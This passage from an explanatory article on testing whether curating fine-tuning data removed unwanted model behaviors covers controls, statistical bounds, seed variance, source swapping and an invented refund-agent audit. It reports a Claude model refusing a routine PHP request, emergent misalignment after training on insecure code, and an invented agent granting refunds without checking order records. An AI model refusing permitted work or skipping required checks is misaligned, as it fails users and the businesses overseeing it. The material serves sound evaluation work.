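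The format of a prompt can have the same effect as its subject. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When they used the system prompt to instruct the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the data, it was still 22.3%.

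The bad examples stayed in the training data in these experiments, so the experiments resemble a filter that misses some examples more than one that removes them all. The test design is useful in both cases. It pairs each plain prompt with a matched prompt that borrows the topic or format of the suspect training data.

A tester may not know which feature of a prompt to vary. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to search for features that trigger the unwanted behavior. One language model writes prompts from randomly chosen features, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and another scores the replies for the behavior. Features of the prompts that drew the worst replies are then more likely to be chosen in the next round. The search found Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing a routine request for PHP code, apparently because the request mentioned vouchers and invoices. Because SURF is designed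 to find failures, its success rate can't be used to estimate how common a failure is in ordinary use.

### Four controls

A low rate in the curated model could have several causes. Each control removes one of them.

| Compare the curated model with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| The starting model, before fine-tuning | Whether fine-tuning added the behavior or the model already had it |
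| A model trained on the unfiltered data | The whole effect of curation, including the effect of having less data |
| A model trained after deleting the same number of random examples | The effect of choosing those particular examples |
| A model trained on another demonstrator's responses to the same situations | Whether the behavior comes from this demonstrator or from the situations and fine-tuning in general |

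Developers are probably most likely to skip the random deletion, even though including it can change the conclusion. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used influence functions to choose half the data for deletion in the financial-advice test described earlier. This removed 71% of the bad advice and cut the rate of misaligned answers by about a third, to 12.2%. But random deletion alone lowered the rate to 13.9%, so choosing the examples gained less than two percentage points.

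The starting model can be a misleading control if it can't do the task. In Rosser and Lee's tests on ordinary assistant habits, this model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When they started its reasoning with "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the difference disappeared. The model already had those habits before fine-tuning, but its rambling hid them.

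A curated model can seem free of a removed behavior only because its training went badly. This happened with one filter that seemed to stop a model from bringing up ethical frameworks. That model also scored like the starting model on every other habit. Every model in the comparison therefore needs a test of ordinary ability too.

### Counting clean runs

If a model shows the behavior at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

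(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the behavior never appears in n independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 150 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 2%, or one run in 50. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The runs have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 15 prompts are not 150 independent trials, because a model that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again. The bound also applies only to the kind of situation tested. If the checker, whether a person or a program, catches only a fraction d of the cases where the behavior occurs, the bound for n runs rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). With a checker that catches 80% of cases, 150 apparently clean runs give a bound of 2.5%.

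### Training seeds

More test runs give a better estimate for one trained model, but they don't show how a model trained on the same data with another random seed would behave, and it may behave very differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt to keep the model from adopting his identity. They dropped one copy in which this had failed, then asked the others their names 1,000 times each under various system prompts. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never answered Hitler, and others did up to 90% of the time.

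Even a different random seed in fine-tuning can change a model's harmfulness score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Suppose a developer trains m models with different seeds and tests each one n times. If σ is the standard deviation of the true rate between seeds, the uncertainty in the average rate is:

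standard error = √( σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn) )

Let p be 35% and σ be 25 percentage points, about the spread in the agent distillation study. With three models, each trained from a different seed and tested 100 times, the standard error is 14.7 points. Testing each model 10,000 times lowers it only to 14.4 points, while training twelve models and testing each 100 times halves it to 7.3 points.

A developer who releases the exact model they tested can rely on that model's count. To claim that the curation worked, or that it will work again at the next retraining, they need to test models trained with several seeds. Even if models from three seeds are all clean, up to 63% of training runs could still produce a bad one, by the same 95% standard.

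### Finding the source

If the behavior remains, the developer can look for its source by exchanging one part of the training process at a time. Google DeepMind's method needs a second process, with its own starting model, prompts and answers, whose finished model doesn't show the behavior. It then works as follows:

1. Train the original starting model on the other process's prompts and answers. If the behavior persists, it probably comes from the starting model, though both datasets may simply leave the matter open.
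2. If the behavior disappears, keep the new prompts but have the original teacher answer them. If the behavior returns, the teacher's answers are enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the cause may lie in the original prompts or in the teacher's answers to them.
3. If the answers are the cause, exchange them for selected groups of prompts to find out which ones matter.

Swapping showed that Gemini's doubt about the date came from its teacher's answers, but other behaviors can have a different source. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar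 biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The main experiment used low-rank fine-tuning, but the pattern also held in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The usual alternative is data attribution, which includes the influence functions described earlier. It takes less compute because the developer can score every example without retraining for each one, but it works poorly when the cause is spread across many examples. Suppose any 100 of 2,000 similar answers are enough to teach a habit. Deleting 50 of them changes nothing, so each one appears harmless, although together they are the whole cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that this kind of redundancy makes attribution less accurate. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which two near-duplicates can each look influential,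 so adding their scores overstates their combined effect.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) shows that tracing a behavior to particular training examples is of limited use for removing it when the cause is spread across many of them. Training an Olmo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice made about 45% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the advice barely changed this. Deleting the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each result comes from 12 training runs, and the scores did identify the worse advice. But a random 5% of the advice was enough to produce the full rate, so no small deletion could have solved the problem.

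Attribution works better when a few examples are responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an Olmo model that had begun to comply with certain harmful requests after training on preferred and rejected answers. Deleting the examples the method flagged and retraining made this compliance significantly less common. Murray and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's false denials either by removing the examples about invented history or by adding examples that accept true facts.

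Swapping answers makes a larger change than deleting a few examples, and it keeps the prompts the same, so its effects are easier to detect. But it requires a suitable second source of answers and a new training run for each swap.

### An invented audit

Suppose an online shop trains an agent to handle complaints, using 20,000 conversations written by a teacher model. The teacher sometimes grants a refund without opening the order record. Curators delete the 600 conversations where it did this, nearly all of them about damaged goods. The shop decides in advance to accept such refunds at a rate of up to 0.5% for each type of complaint.

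The shop searches the remaining 19,400 conversations again and finds no unchecked refunds. It doesn't take this as evidence that the behavior is gone, so it tests the agent. On held-out conversations, the agent chooses the same action as the teacher 98% of the time, but this isn't conclusive either, so the shop builds a simulated store in which customers reply and refunds go through. It writes ordinary complaints and complaints about damaged goods modeled on the deleted conversations, and counts both unchecked refunds and unchecked store credit.

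For each type of training data, the shop trains three agents with different seeds. It tests each agent on 1,000 ordinary complaints and 500 about damaged goods, using different complaints for each of the three. It tests the starting model on all of these complaints.

| Agent | Ordinary complaints (3,000) | Damaged goods (1,500) | Damaged goods, range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 (0.2%) | 15 (1.0%) | – |
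| All conversations kept | 90 (3.0%) | 330 (22.0%) | 20–24% |
| 600 random conversations deleted | 87 (2.9%) | 315 (21.0%) | 18–24% |
| 600 bad conversations deleted | 0 | 270 (18.0%) | 9–28% |
| Another teacher's answers to the same prompts | 3 (0.1%) | 30 (2.0%) | 1.6–2.4% |

Deletion worked on ordinary complaints. The upper bound on the behavior's rate is 0.1% for the three curated agents on average and 0.3% for any one of them. The random deletion shows that the drop was not caused by having less data. If the shop had tested only these complaints, it would have released the agent.

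On damaged goods, random deletion could explain any improvement in the curated agents, since the ranges overlap. Training on the other teacher's answers produced a far lower rate, which suggests that the behavior comes from the original teacher. The trained agents all resolve about nine complaints in ten, so none of their low rates is simply the result of failing at the task. The starting model resolves only half, so its 1.0% rate may be misleadingly low.

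The shop then looks for the source. Training a different starting model on the curated data still gives a rate of 16%, so the original starting model isn't the cause. Deleting another 200 conversations with the highest influence scores gives 17%. The shop then restores the 600 deleted prompts with the other teacher's answers and leaves the remaining 19,400 conversations unchanged. The rate falls to 24 in 1,500, or 1.6%. As with Gemini's date prompts, the original teacher's other answers must have been the source of the habit.

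Deletion failed for damaged goods and replacement fixed most of the problem, but the remaining 1.6% is still more than three times the shop's limit. The shop therefore changes its software to block any refund or credit until the agent has opened the order record. It also writes new complaints for the next test, because it used the old ones to choose the repair.
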